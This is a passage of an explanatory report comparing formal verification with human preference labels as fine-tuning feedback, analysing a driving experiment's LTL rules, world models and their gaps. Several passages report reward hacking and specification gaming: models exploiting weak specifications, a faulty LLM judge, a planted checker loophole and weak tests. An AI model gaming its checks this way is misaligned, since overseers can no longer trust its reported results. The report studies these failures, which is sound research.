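# Formal verification and human preference labels as feedback for safety-critical fine-tuning

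## Two sources of feedback and the argument for replacing human raters

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned to predict how text continues. It makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, so it needs a signal about which outputs are better. People have supplied much of that signal by comparing pairs of answers. Formal verification, which uses mathematical logic to establish whether a program or machine meets a written requirement, is another source. Where engineers can state a safety requirement exactly, software can check every output against it without anyone reading the output. Since 2023, several research groups have proposed replacing human raters with these checks in work where mistakes are dangerous, such as driving and robot control. The proposal depends on five assumptions, each of which can fail while the others hold.

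### How comparisons train a model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for collecting preference labels. A model that has already had some training on good examples produces two answers to a prompt $x$, and a person reads both and picks one. The preference label consists of the prompt, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. It doesn't include the rater's reason or how strongly they preferred the answer, so a rater who picked the safer of two driving instructions leaves the same kind of record as a rater who picked the better written one.

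Learning from such records takes an assumption about how the choices arise. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The score stands for whatever makes raters choose an answer, which may or may not be its safety.

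In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers next fit a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. They adjust it until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the average score. A penalty, weighted by $\beta$, grows as the language model's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy, the reference model. Without the penalty, the language model could start producing text unlike anything the raters compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

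Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective with no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: the best policy under that objective gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a normalizing constant. One can turn this round and write the score as $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities under the trained model and the reference model. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model's own probabilities:

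$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

If $\beta = 0.1$ and a pair's log-probability ratios are +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one, the model gives the preferred answer about 7.4 times its reference probability and the rejected answer about 37% of its own. The bracket is 3, its product with $\beta$ is 0.3, and the loss is $-\ln\sigma(0.3)$, about 0.55. At the start of training, when the two models are identical, both ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the two ratios were swapped, the loss would be 0.85 and the next update would be stronger, because the gradient gives more weight to pairs that the model orders wrongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler implementation and more stable training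 than training through a reward model. The loss also has no term for who or what decided which answer was $y_w$, which matters for the rest of the report.

### A requirement that software can check

A formal specification is a requirement written in a language with exact semantics, so software can check whether an object satisfies it. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a common choice for systems that act over time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) introduces LTL to roboticists. LTL formulas are built from propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a single moment, such as "the light is green". The connectives "and", "or", "not" and "implies" combine propositions, and four temporal operators extend them over a sequence of states. "Next" refers to the following moment. "Eventually", written ◇, means now or at some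 later moment, and "always", written □, means now and at every later moment. "Until" joins two statements and requires the first to hold up to a moment when the second becomes true.

A junction with one traffic light is enough to show how a check runs. The light goes from green to yellow to red and back to green, and at each step it may change or stay as it is. This description of the surroundings is the world model. A simple controller for the car has two states. In "wait" it reads the light, and if the light is green it switches to "go". In "go" it drives straight on. The specification is

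□(¬green → ¬go straight),

or in words: at every moment, if the light is not green, the car is not driving straight on.

A verifier is software that checks an object against a formal specification. The kind that suits this case is a model checker, which explores every state the system can reach. The light's three colours and the controller's two states make six combinations. In one possible run, the light is green while the controller is in "wait", then the light is yellow while the controller is in "go", so the car drives on yellow. The model checker returns this run as a counterexample, a concrete sequence of states that violates the specification. An engineer can see from it that the controller acted on a reading one step old. If the controller reads the light in the same step in which it moves, no reachable combination breaks the rule, and the verdict covers every possible run of this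 small system, however long.

A car that never moves also satisfies the rule. A careful designer would add something like □(green → ◇¬stop), which requires that a green light always eventually lead to movement. The model checker could not supply this second rule, because it comes from what the designer wants the car to do.

### A verdict in place of a choice

*Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) replaced human raters with a formal verifier. A language model wrote driving instructions, software turned these into controllers, and a model checker tested each controller against 15 LTL rules. Of two answers to the same task, the one that met more rules became the preferred one. If one answer meets 14 rules and another meets 12, the first enters the DPO loss as $y_w$ and the second as $y_l$, just as if a human had chosen between them. Ten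 answers to the same task yield up to 45 pairs.

Ranking outputs by the number of rules they meet is crude, though. Three of the 15 rules require the car to move eventually when it is allowed to. In a world model with both traffic lights and stop signs, a car that stands still forever breaks those three and meets the other 12. An output that breaks only the rule against driving straight on with a pedestrian in front meets 14 and would rank higher, but a human rater might well choose the stationary car.

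Verdicts can also enter training as a verifier reward, which reinforcement learning trains the model to maximize. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the standard arrangement. The model produces a group of answers to one prompt, each answer scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and training compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25, so training makes the two passing answers more likely and the six failing ones less likely. If all eight fail, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Preference pairs have the same problem when the two answers tie.

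The first of three claimed gains over human raters is lower cost. Yang and colleagues call human feedback labor-intensive and costly, and point out that automatic ranking can produce as many data points as the developer wants. People still have to write the rules and the world model, but they do that once per domain and reuse them for every pair. *LAD-VF* (2025), a paper on robot planning, also objects to the labor, and claims that relying on subjective feedback makes the human methods incapable of safety-critical tasks. That claim is too broad, since a person can recognize many dangerous plans on sight, and choosing the rules also took judgment. *LAD-VF* also notes that training on verifier feedback typically needs large amounts of data and computation, which should be counted in the comparison.

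The next claimed gain is consistency. Two raters may disagree about a pair, while a verifier that applies a fixed rule to a fixed object should give the same result every time. In practice, some program verifiers are less consistent than one would expect. Donaldson (2026) reports in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that renaming a variable or reordering two assertions can make a previously successful proof fail or time out.

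The claim about rare cases is the most interesting of the three. A rater who reads a set of instructions imagines a few typical situations, while a model checker checks all of them, including the one in which the light changes at the wrong instant. Yang and colleagues argue that human inspection could hardly catch one such case that their model checker found. They did not test human inspectors, so the argument is plausible but untested. It applies most strongly to answers whose faults a reader cannot see, where human ratings are least reliable.

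### What has to be true for the replacement to work

Put as an argument, the case for replacing raters has these premises:

1. People can write the safety requirement as a formal specification.
2. Software can turn the model's output into an object that a verifier can check.
3. The world model is adequate for the requirement.
4. The verifier is sound, and affordable at the scale of training.
5. What the model learns from the verdicts carries over to new prompts.

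Writing the requirement down can be difficult. Donaldson quotes an old defence of formal methods, that any practicing engineer can learn the necessary mathematics, and replies that in his experience specifications are harder to write than that suggests. Training makes the problem worse because it can produce behavior that satisfies the written requirement without doing what its author intended. This is called specification gaming, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that models did it when given weak specifications of programs. Some requirements may have no adequate wording at all. "Do not help someone cause harm" lacks an exact meaning, unlike "do not drive straight on unless the light is green", which has one once someone has defined its propositions.

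A program is already a formal object, so it needs less translation before verification than advice in English. For English advice, Yang and colleagues asked the language model to rephrase its own steps using a fixed list of propositions and actions, then used an algorithm to build a controller from the rephrased steps. They acknowledge that the rephrasing can introduce mistakes. The model checker checks the controller, so its verdict applies to the original sentences only as far as the translation is faithful.

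A world model can be adequate without being complete. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which sets out a general framework of world model, specification and verifier, says that the necessary level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. It adds that the model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. Suppose someone had modelled the junction above with a light that never changes while a car is waiting. The faulty controller would have passed, with a valid proof, and would still drive through yellow lights on a real road. Yang and colleagues prove that if the world model captures every transition the real system allows, a rule that holds in the model also holds in operation. If the model omits any of these transitions, the guarantee no longer applies.

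Allowing every transition as a precaution makes the check require more computation and reject good controllers because of events that never happen, such as a pedestrian who appears and vanishes at every step. The driving vocabulary has ten propositions, which make 1,024 possible combinations and more than a million ordered pairs of them.

A verifier is sound if it never accepts an object that violates the specification. Gupta and Joshi find that the damage from a faulty checker depends less on how often it errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. Random errors mostly slow training down. Gupta and Joshi also review a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker with a planted fault rewarded answers that contained the word "python". The model trained with this checker solved 0.6% of the arithmetic tasks, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.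 Unlike a human rater's occasional mistakes, which are scattered, a loophole in a checker rewards the same wrong behavior every time the model finds it.

The premise that verification is practical has changed most in plausibility. The number of states in a system typically grows exponentially with the number of its parts, and for software with unbounded memory most interesting questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case. Where automated methods fail, people have written long proofs by hand. Donaldson's example is seL4, a verified operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof. He now thinks that language models may remove much of this work, since they write proofs well and an independent proof checker can confirm a proof regardless of who wrote it. He reports a step change in his own work with the frontier models of late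 2025. Making proofs easier to write does not make it easier to state the requirement or build the world model.

Research on programming provides direct evidence on the last premise. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used verifier rewards to train a 35-billion-parameter model on programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, then tested it on tasks not used in training. The share of programs that the model both wrote and proved rose from 67.9% to 92.4% on new Dafny tasks and from 17.2% to 36.6% on Rust tasks, although training had included neither Rust nor its verifier. The skill does transfer, then, but the model still failed nearly two thirds of the Rust tasks. These results on code do not settle the separate empirical question of how far a driving model's habits would apply at a junction that no rule mentions.

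### A verified output and a verified model

Even if all five premises hold, fine-tuning only makes the model produce acceptable outputs more often. A proof that one controller obeys the traffic rules does not cover the next controller the model writes, whether for a different prompt or for the same prompt with different random choices. The DPO example showed that training cannot guarantee acceptable outputs, because the rejected answer still had 37% of its reference probability after a successful update. Ma and colleagues' best result on new Dafny tasks, 92.4%, still leaves about one program in thirteen without a proof.

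Verifying the model itself would mean proving that its output has the required property for every prompt in some domain. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that this is infeasible when the domain is all texts up to a certain length, because the number of texts grows exponentially with the length and a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to query every one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens. The proof becomes tractable only for domains with enough structure to describe symbolically.

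*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on the probability that a model's response to a single prompt has a given property. It explores the tree of possible responses, always taking the most probable unfinished branch next, and adds up the probability of responses that pass, responses that fail and branches it has not resolved. If these totals are 70%, 10% and 20%, the probability of a pass is between 70% and 90%. A developer who requires at least 95% can stop the search at that point and label the prompt risky.

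Wadhwa and colleagues obtained guarantees that models are unsafe on some prompts. Across five openly available models and three tasks (leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language), they certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based method. They also drew at random from a collection of adversarial instructions wrapped around the same request, and concluded with 95% confidence that, for every model and task, at least 42% of the instructions in the collection were risky.

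The practical alternative is to keep the verifier after training and run it on each output before the output is used. According to Ma and colleagues, most systems that pair language models with program verifiers already work this way and never change the model's weights. The assurance then comes from this check, and fine-tuning only reduces how often outputs fail it. This works for a company that controls its own service, but Wadhwa and colleagues point out that an adversary can remove the check when the weights are public.

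### Proofs, analysers, tests and judges

Much of what researchers call automated verification is weaker than a proof, and a training signal has the same weaknesses as the check that produces it. A proof from a model checker covers every run of the modelled system, and one from a program verifier covers every permitted input of the program, but either establishes only the formal statement. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks with 4,833 findings, including statements so empty that proving them establishes nothing.

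Static analysis examines code without running it. Some analysers check an over-approximation of everything the program could do, so they catch every violation within their scope but also raise false alarms. Others search for known dangerous patterns and can miss a flaw written in an unfamiliar way. No algorithm can decide in general whether code is secure, so an analyser that always gives an answer will sometimes be wrong.

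Execution tests run the program on chosen inputs, or the controller in a simulator, and check the resulting behavior. Donaldson repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Tests miss enough bugs to matter for training. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, 80-fold, measured success fell by up to 28.9%. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, an automated attacker searched for patches known to be wrong that would still pass the tests of a widely used set of repository repairs, and it found them for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

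The loosest kind of check gives a language model a rule in ordinary English and asks whether an output complies. It can cover requirements that no one can formalize, but it lacks exact semantics. On a set of mathematics problems, a language model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none. Models under training learn to produce outputs that the judge wrongly accepts. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the outputs became only the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge approved.

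Better judges exist, but they correct only scoring errors, and the scoring criteria themselves can be wrong. In one of the surveyed experiments, a strong judge scored medical answers against a written list of criteria, and its scoring errors did not increase during training. In a held-out evaluation, which was not used for training, other judges compared the answers without the list and preferred the model from before training on 78.4% of the prompts.

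## Driving controllers ranked by a model checker

In the driving experiment by Yang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin, a model checker supplied every preference label. They posted the work in 2023, presented it at the MLSys conference in 2024, and called the method direct preference optimization via automated feedback (DPO-AF). The language model was Llama2-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model from 2023, so its scores are dated. But the way the method turns sentences into verdicts, and the ways those verdicts can be wrong, do not depend on the model's size.

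### From driving advice to an automaton

Before the language model writes anything, people supply the rules, the world model and a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has ten propositions: three about lights (green traffic light, green left-turn light, flashing left-turn light), three about other cars (opposite, from the left, from the right), three about pedestrians (at the left, at the right, in front) and one for a stop sign. It also has four actions (stop, turn left, turn right and go straight).

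For the task "turn right at the traffic light", Llama2 wrote five steps before any fine-tuning: watch for the light, start moving forward when it turns green, look left for traffic near the junction, check for pedestrians on the right if nothing is coming from the left, and turn right if it is safe. In response to a second query, the model rewrote these steps in the fixed vocabulary. "Start moving forward" became the action "go straight", and "if it is safe" became the narrower condition that no pedestrian is at the right.

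Software then split the sentences into conditions and verb phrases, and GLM2FSA, an algorithm from the group's earlier work, assembled them into a finite automaton. This is a set of states connected by arrows, each labeled with a condition and an action. The controller waits until an arrow's condition holds, then follows the arrow while performing its action. The right-turn controller has six states, $q_0$ to $q_5$, one for each of the five steps and one for after the turn.

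### The product automaton and the right turn

The world model for a junction with a traffic light has five states, $p_0$ to $p_4$. Each stands for a combination of propositions, such as a green light with a pedestrian at the right, and an arrow joins two states if the second can follow the first. To check a controller, software combines it with the world model into a product automaton, whose states are pairs $(p,q)$ of a world state and a controller state. The product has a step

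$$(p,q) \xrightarrow{\;a\;} (p',q') \quad\text{if}\quad \delta(q,\lambda(p),a,q')=1 \;\text{ and }\; \delta_M(p,p')=1.$$

Here $\lambda(p)$ is the set of propositions true in $p$. The first condition means the controller has an arrow from $q$ to $q'$ that these propositions permit and that performs action $a$. The second means the world can change from $p$ to $p'$. The step's label consists of $\lambda(p)$ and $a$, and the LTL rules apply to infinite sequences of these labels. Every run begins in $q_0$, with the world in any of its states. Five world states and six controller states give at most 30 pairs, which NuSMV, an open-source model checker, can search in full.

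The action $a$ does not occur in the second condition, so the car's actions never affect its surroundings, including other road users. The model also has no distances or speeds, and Yang and colleagues note that verification assumes every action succeeds. "Stop" therefore takes effect at once, even on ice. A rule can forbid turning right while a pedestrian is at the right, but no rule can refer to a collision, because the vocabulary has no proposition for one.

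NuSMV found that the right-turn controller broke the rule against turning right while a car is coming from the left or a pedestrian is at the right. The counterexample was $(p_0,q_3), (p_4,q_4), (p_1,q_5)$. In $q_3$ the controller checks for a car from the left, detects none and moves to $q_4$, where it checks for a pedestrian. During this check, the light turns red and a car arrives from the left. The controller detects no pedestrian and turns right without checking for cars again.

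After fine-tuning, the model's answer to the same task had three steps: observe the light, check for a car from the left and a pedestrian at the right, and turn right if neither is there. Both checks are now part of the same transition as the turn, so conditions cannot change between checking and turning. This controller met every rule.

Yang and colleagues expected human inspectors to miss the edge case in which a car arrives during the pedestrian check, though they did not test any inspectors. Someone reading the original five steps might not object to them, because the last step was to turn "if it is safe", and most drivers would take that to include another look to the left. Much of the fault arose when the model rewrote this condition as a check for pedestrians only.

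A human reader might instead have objected to the fine-tuned answer, which tells the driver to observe the light but gives the same instructions whatever its colour. In most of the United States a driver may turn right on red, but only after a full stop, and no rule in the set requires the stop to come before the turn. To test the claim fairly, researchers could show drivers or engineers the sentences, and perhaps the automata, and count how many find each fault.

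Whether the new controller passes also depends on how the model treats time. In the definition of the product, an action occurs in the same step as the propositions that permitted it. The NuSMV code in Yang and colleagues' appendix instead sets the next action from the present readings, and lets cars and pedestrians come and go freely before that action occurs. Read literally, the code allows a car to arrive after the controller checks but before it turns, and the fine-tuned controller would then break the same rule as the old one. A real car always takes some time between checking and moving, so someone has to decide how much can happen in that interval.

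### Training and results

Ranking the answers by the number of rules they met produced about 3,000 pairs for DPO. To save memory, Yang and colleagues kept each large weight matrix $W$ fixed and trained a small correction $AB$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a correction of width 8, this reduces the number of trainable parameters from 16.8 million to about 66,000.

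The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 20 passes through the data, up to 200 passes. They asked each copy for driving instructions and verified the resulting controllers. The share of rules met rose from 60% (about nine rules) to above 90% (between 13 and 14). It rose on both training tasks and validation tasks absent from the training pairs, so the model had learned more than a fixed set of answers.

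The training curves average five runs with different random seeds. The runs hardly differed, which Yang and colleagues attribute to every run starting from the same weights, with only the order of the data changed. The five runs therefore show that the optimization is stable, but they don't test the method with another base model or set of rules. In their conference talk, they also reported nearly 100% preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This measures how well the model reproduces the verifier's rankings, whether or not those rankings are right.

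The validation tasks were new, but they were scored with the same 15 rules that had produced the training pairs, so the rise in the validation score is not evidence from a held-out measure. If a rule rewarded bad driving, a model that learned to satisfy it would score higher in both training and validation. Yang and colleagues expect some overfitting to the driving vocabulary, but argue that it gives stronger guarantees of meeting critical specifications. This argument holds only to the extent that the specifications are good.

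They also ran controllers in Carla, a driving simulator. Carla can report which objects are near the car, so software could record each run as a sequence of propositions and actions and check it against the rules. For the first five rules, a larger share of runs complied after fine-tuning than before. The simulator has its own traffic, so this tests whether the improvement holds outside the hand-made world model. It doesn't test the rules themselves, because the same rules were used again.

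Yang and colleagues conclude that simulation gives feedback consistent with formal verification and can replace it where no world model exists. Their evidence is that both scores went up. To show that simulation can replace verification as a source of preference labels, they would have needed to check how often the two rank the same pair of answers in the same order.

The experiment did not include a model trained on human labels. In their poster, Yang and colleagues say they aim to eliminate the need for human labeling and complain that human feedback is often inconsistent, but every result compares the model with itself before training. The results show that a model checker's verdicts can serve as preference labels and raise compliance with the checked rules, but not whether they work better than human raters' labels. Testing that would require training two copies of Llama2 on the same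 pairs of answers, one using people's choices and the other using NuSMV's verdicts, and comparing them on a driving test designed independently of both sets of labels. Later work on robot plans, such as *LAD-VF*, keeps the verifier but drops the fine-tuning, partly because a fine-tuned model's decision-making is still a black box.

### What the 15 rules allow

The appendix lists all 15 rules for the car as LTL formulas, which are put into words below. Every rule except rule 7 applies at every moment.

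| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | If there is a pedestrian, it eventually stops |
| 2 | If there is an oncoming car and the left-turn light is not green, it does not turn left |
| 3 | Unless the traffic light is green, it does not drive straight on |
| 4 | If there is a stop sign, it eventually stops |
| 5 | If a car comes from the left or a pedestrian is at the right, it does not turn right |
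| 6 | It takes one of the four actions |
| 7 | If the traffic light or the left-turn light is ever green, it eventually moves |
| 8 | Unless the traffic light is green, it eventually stops |
| 9 | If a car comes from the left, it turns neither left nor right |
| 10 | If the traffic light is green, it eventually moves |
| 11 | If it turns right without a green traffic light, no car comes from the left |
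| 12 | If it turns left without a green left-turn light, no car comes from the right, the left or the opposite side |
| 13 | If there is a stop sign and no car comes from either side, it eventually moves |
| 14 | If it drives straight on, no pedestrian is in front |
| 15 | If it turns right at a stop sign, no car comes from the left |

Yang and colleagues do not discuss gaps in this list. The gaps described here come from an independent comparison of the formulas with the answers and world models in the appendix.

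Rule 1 requires the car to stop at some time after a pedestrian appears but sets no deadline, so a car that drives into the pedestrian and then stops at the next red light satisfies it. Rule 4 has the same defect for stop signs. Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code requires drivers to stop behind the line, and *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes it as a duty to stop at the junction until there is a safe gap, which specifies both where to stop and when to leave.

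The LTL formula □(stop sign → (stop until safe gap)) allows a driver who finds a safe gap on arrival to roll through without stopping, because "until" holds as soon as its second part is true. The Highway Code forbids this. To rule it out, the formula has to identify the moment of arrival. One way is □((¬stop sign and next stop sign) → next stop), which means that if there is no sign now and there is one at the next step, the car is stationary at that next step.

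In the appendix's left-turn example, the instruction to wait for oncoming traffic disappeared after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model's instructions were to wait for the left-turn light to turn green, wait for oncoming traffic to clear, and then turn. Afterwards, they were to stop if the left-turn light is not green and to turn left if it is. Yang and colleagues report that the first version failed rule 12 and the second passed all 15 rules.

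The old controller probably failed for the same reason as the right-turn one. It turns one step after its last check for oncoming traffic, regardless of the left-turn light, so the light may have gone out and a car may have appeared by then. The shorter answer checks the light and turns in the same step, which is normally lawful because a green arrow gives the turning car priority. But an oncoming car can run a red light, so a rater comparing the answers might well prefer the one that tells the driver to look. The rule count doesn't reflect the missing check for oncoming traffic, because rules 2 and 12 restrict turns across that traffic only while the left-turn light is not green.

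No rule refers to a pedestrian at the left, although the vocabulary includes a term for one. The car may therefore turn left towards a person crossing the road it is entering, as long as it stops later to satisfy rule 1. The rules also allow a left turn on red at a junction with no other cars, because rule 3 covers only driving straight on and rule 12 is satisfied if the road is clear. The sample code in the appendix contains a stricter formula, which permits a left turn only on a green or flashing arrow, but it isn't one of the 15 rules.

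Rule 3 can also be too strict. At a stop sign without a traffic light, "green traffic light" is false, so the formula never allows the car to drive straight on. Good instructions for crossing this kind of junction would lose a point.

### Rules that cannot fail, and rules that count twice

A controller can pass a rule because the world model never includes the situation the rule covers. Verification engineers call this a vacuous pass. Rule 9 forbids turning left while a car is coming from the left, and the fine-tuned left-turn controller never checks for one. It passes because the world model for that junction has no cars from the left. Its three states are a green left-turn light, no green left-turn light, and no green left-turn light plus an oncoming car or a pedestrian at the left.

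With so few propositions, no controller can break rules 4, 5, 9, 10, 11, 13, 14 or 15 there. Nor can any controller break rule 6, because the NuSMV code allows only the four actions it lists. Every controller therefore meets at least nine of the 15 rules, or 60%, which is also the share of rules that the model met before training. The match may be a coincidence, since the reported figure covers many tasks and Yang and colleagues also describe merging the separate world models into one. Still, 60% means little unless we know how many of the rules a controller could have broken.

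The most troubling case is Rule 14, the only rule against driving straight at a person. Yang and colleagues print world models for five kinds of junction, and the rule cannot fail in any of them because none has a state with a pedestrian in front of the car. NuSMV therefore did not flag the first right-turn controller for going straight on at green without checking ahead.

The rules that can fail overlap. Yang and colleagues name only rule 5 as broken by the right-turn counterexample, but turning in front of a car from the left also breaks rule 9, and because the light was red, it breaks rule 11 too. The controller therefore loses three points for one mistake. Rules 11 and 15 require nothing that rule 5 doesn't, and rule 2 adds nothing to rule 12. These redundant rules only give some mistakes more weight, and nobody seems to have chosen those weights deliberately.

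Suppose a world model does include pedestrians in front of the car. An answer that drives straight through a green light into a pedestrian breaks only rule 14 and scores 14. An answer that turns right on red at an empty junction and never needs to stop again breaks only rule 8 and also scores 14. The two tie, so they yield no preference pair. The right-turn answer that breaks three rules scores 12 and would rank below the one that hits the pedestrian. To avoid this, people would have to rank the rules by importance.

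### Who checks the rules

Raters can compare answers without knowing formal logic, but the people who replace them have to write formulas and notice when one is wrong. They can't take these formulas directly from the traffic code. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff studied German intersection law and found that current traffic rules are ambiguous and must be made concrete before a machine can interpret them. "Car from left" in the Texas vocabulary is also ambiguous. It may or may not include a car on the left waiting at its own red light, and under rule 9 that determines whether anyone may turn.

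Two studies measured how well people handle such formulas. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports four rounds of surveys, conducted over two years, of students in a logic course and 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether given sequences satisfied a formula. They made errors most often when translating English into LTL, which is what people do when they write a rule. The study began after two members of the team heard a roboticist introduce LTL with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

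In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested the other task, checking a specification that someone else has written. They showed 62 people specifications for a team in a game of capture the flag and asked whether every plan that met the specification would win. The formulas were in signal temporal logic, which is similar to LTL but handles numerical values and time limits. Participants chose among three answers and were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. When a specification allowed plans that lost, they were wrong more often than right, and they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in the right ones. Rewriting the formulas as English text or decision trees made no significant difference.

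Most of the 62 participants had little training in formal methods, and those with more did somewhat better, so a specialist team would probably beat these figures. It matters more here that participants tended to err by accepting specifications that permitted failure, and "pedestrian implies eventually stop" is one such specification.

### Carrying the guarantee to the road

The theorem by Yang and colleagues that extends NuSMV's verdict to a real system has a short proof. Let $S$ be the real system, $C$ the controller, $M$ the world model, $\Phi$ a rule and $G(C,S)$ the record of propositions and actions when the controller operates in the system. If $M$ captures complete information, meaning every transition that $S$ allows, then

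$$M \otimes C \models \Phi \;\Longrightarrow\; G(C,S) \models \Phi,$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies" and $M \otimes C$ is the product automaton.

If the model checker finds no counterexample, no real run breaks the rule. If a real run did break it, that run would also be a path through the product automaton, because the world model contains every transition that the system allows. The model checker would then have returned that path as a counterexample.

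This argument is sound for rules that a single bad moment can break, such as rule 5. The six of the 15 rules that contain "eventually" (1, 4, 7, 8, 10 and 13) need more care, because the product automaton has infinite runs while a record of real operation ends after a finite number of steps. If the record ends at step 100, a controller that is certain to stop at step 150 satisfies "eventually stop" in the product, but its record contains no stop and would count as a violation. The theorem as stated does not cover this case. In practice, a deadline, such as a stop within three steps, would solve the problem and would also improve rule 1.

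The completeness condition is harder to meet. At a real junction, pedestrians step in front of cars, and drivers run red lights while someone else has a green arrow. The world models printed in the paper leave these events out, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a junction where they can happen. Yang and colleagues suggest using recorded runs to check a model for completeness. This would prove a model incomplete if any run contained a transition that the model lacks, but no number of runs could prove it complete.

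In a model that allows every transition as a precaution, the fine-tuned left-turn controller would break rule 9, because it turns on a green arrow without checking for a car from the left. Its perfect score therefore depends on the assumption that cross traffic always obeys its own light.

### The detector that supplies the propositions

A controller on a real car acts on propositions such as "pedestrian at right", and a vision model has to decide from camera images whether they are true. Yang and colleagues argue that, because the controller's decisions depend only on visual observations, it will behave the same way in simulation and in reality if the vision model performs equally well in both. They conclude that a controller that meets the rules in simulation will then also meet them on the road.

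To support the premise, they ran Grounded SAM, an object detector from 2023, on images from Carla and on NuImages, a collection of real driving photographs. They sorted the detections by confidence score and compared accuracy at each level for cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. The accuracy curves for simulated and real images were close. They conclude from this that the controllers can be used directly in real driving systems "with the same degree of formal guarantee".

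That conclusion is too strong. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 20, both in simulation and on the road. Its error rate is consistent, but in 1,000 right turns with a pedestrian on the right, it would report an empty crossing about 50 times. Each time, the controller would obey rule 5 according to the detector's readings and turn towards the person. The Carla scores don't include this risk, because the propositions in those runs came from the simulator's record of where everything was.

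The detector can also have the same average accuracy in the simulator and on the street but make different mistakes, for example missing distant figures in the simulator and children behind parked cars on the street. Even when it finds a person, whether "pedestrian at right" is true depends on how far to the right still counts, and on whether someone waiting on the kerb or pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. None of the 15 rules defines these cases, so the detector's output determines them image by image, and NuSMV uses that output without checking it.

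## Robot plans checked against written safety rules

In the driving experiment, the model checker examined automata built from English advice, and some faults came from rewording that advice. The same group at the University of Texas at Austin later asked language models for programs instead. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a list of functions a robot can run, and the model wrote a short program for each task. Some functions report on the surroundings, such as `pedestrian_observed()`, and others control the robot, such as `velocity_publisher()`, which sets it moving, and `stop()`. The robot runs the program as written, so the model checker's verdict applies to something much closer to the robot's actual behavior.

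Software parses the program and uses fixed rules to turn each keyword, such as "if" or "while", into part of an automaton. It can't convert programs that use constructs the rules don't cover. The world model allows any combination of sensor readings to follow any other, which is practical here because these robots had only a few propositions.

For a right turn, the model wrote two programs, which the researchers checked against

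□(pedestrian → next ¬publish velocity),

meaning that whenever the robot observes a pedestrian, it does not drive at the next step. The first program stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again. The counterexample was a second pedestrian who arrives after the stop. The other program passed. In an indoor task, a robot had to fetch a backpack and could ask for help only if both a person and the backpack were in the room. One program asked a person for help, heard "no", and asked the next person without checking whether the first had walked off with the backpack.

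### Training only on plans that pass

The model wrote several programs per task and was then fine-tuned to imitate those that met every specification. Unlike in the driving experiment's ranking, a program that breaks the pedestrian rule never enters the training data, however many other rules it meets. However, the model learns nothing from programs that fail, even those that nearly passed.

Fine-tuning with 100 examples and three driving rules raised the probability of meeting the rules by more than 50%, to nearly 100%, on separate driving tasks. The probability rose by 30% on average for an indoor robot and a robot dog, which had their own functions and rules. However, the original model did about as well on the driving tasks when its prompt included one worked example.

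One of the three rules looks wrong as printed:

□(¬(pedestrian ∨ car ∨ ¬stop sign) → next ¬stop).

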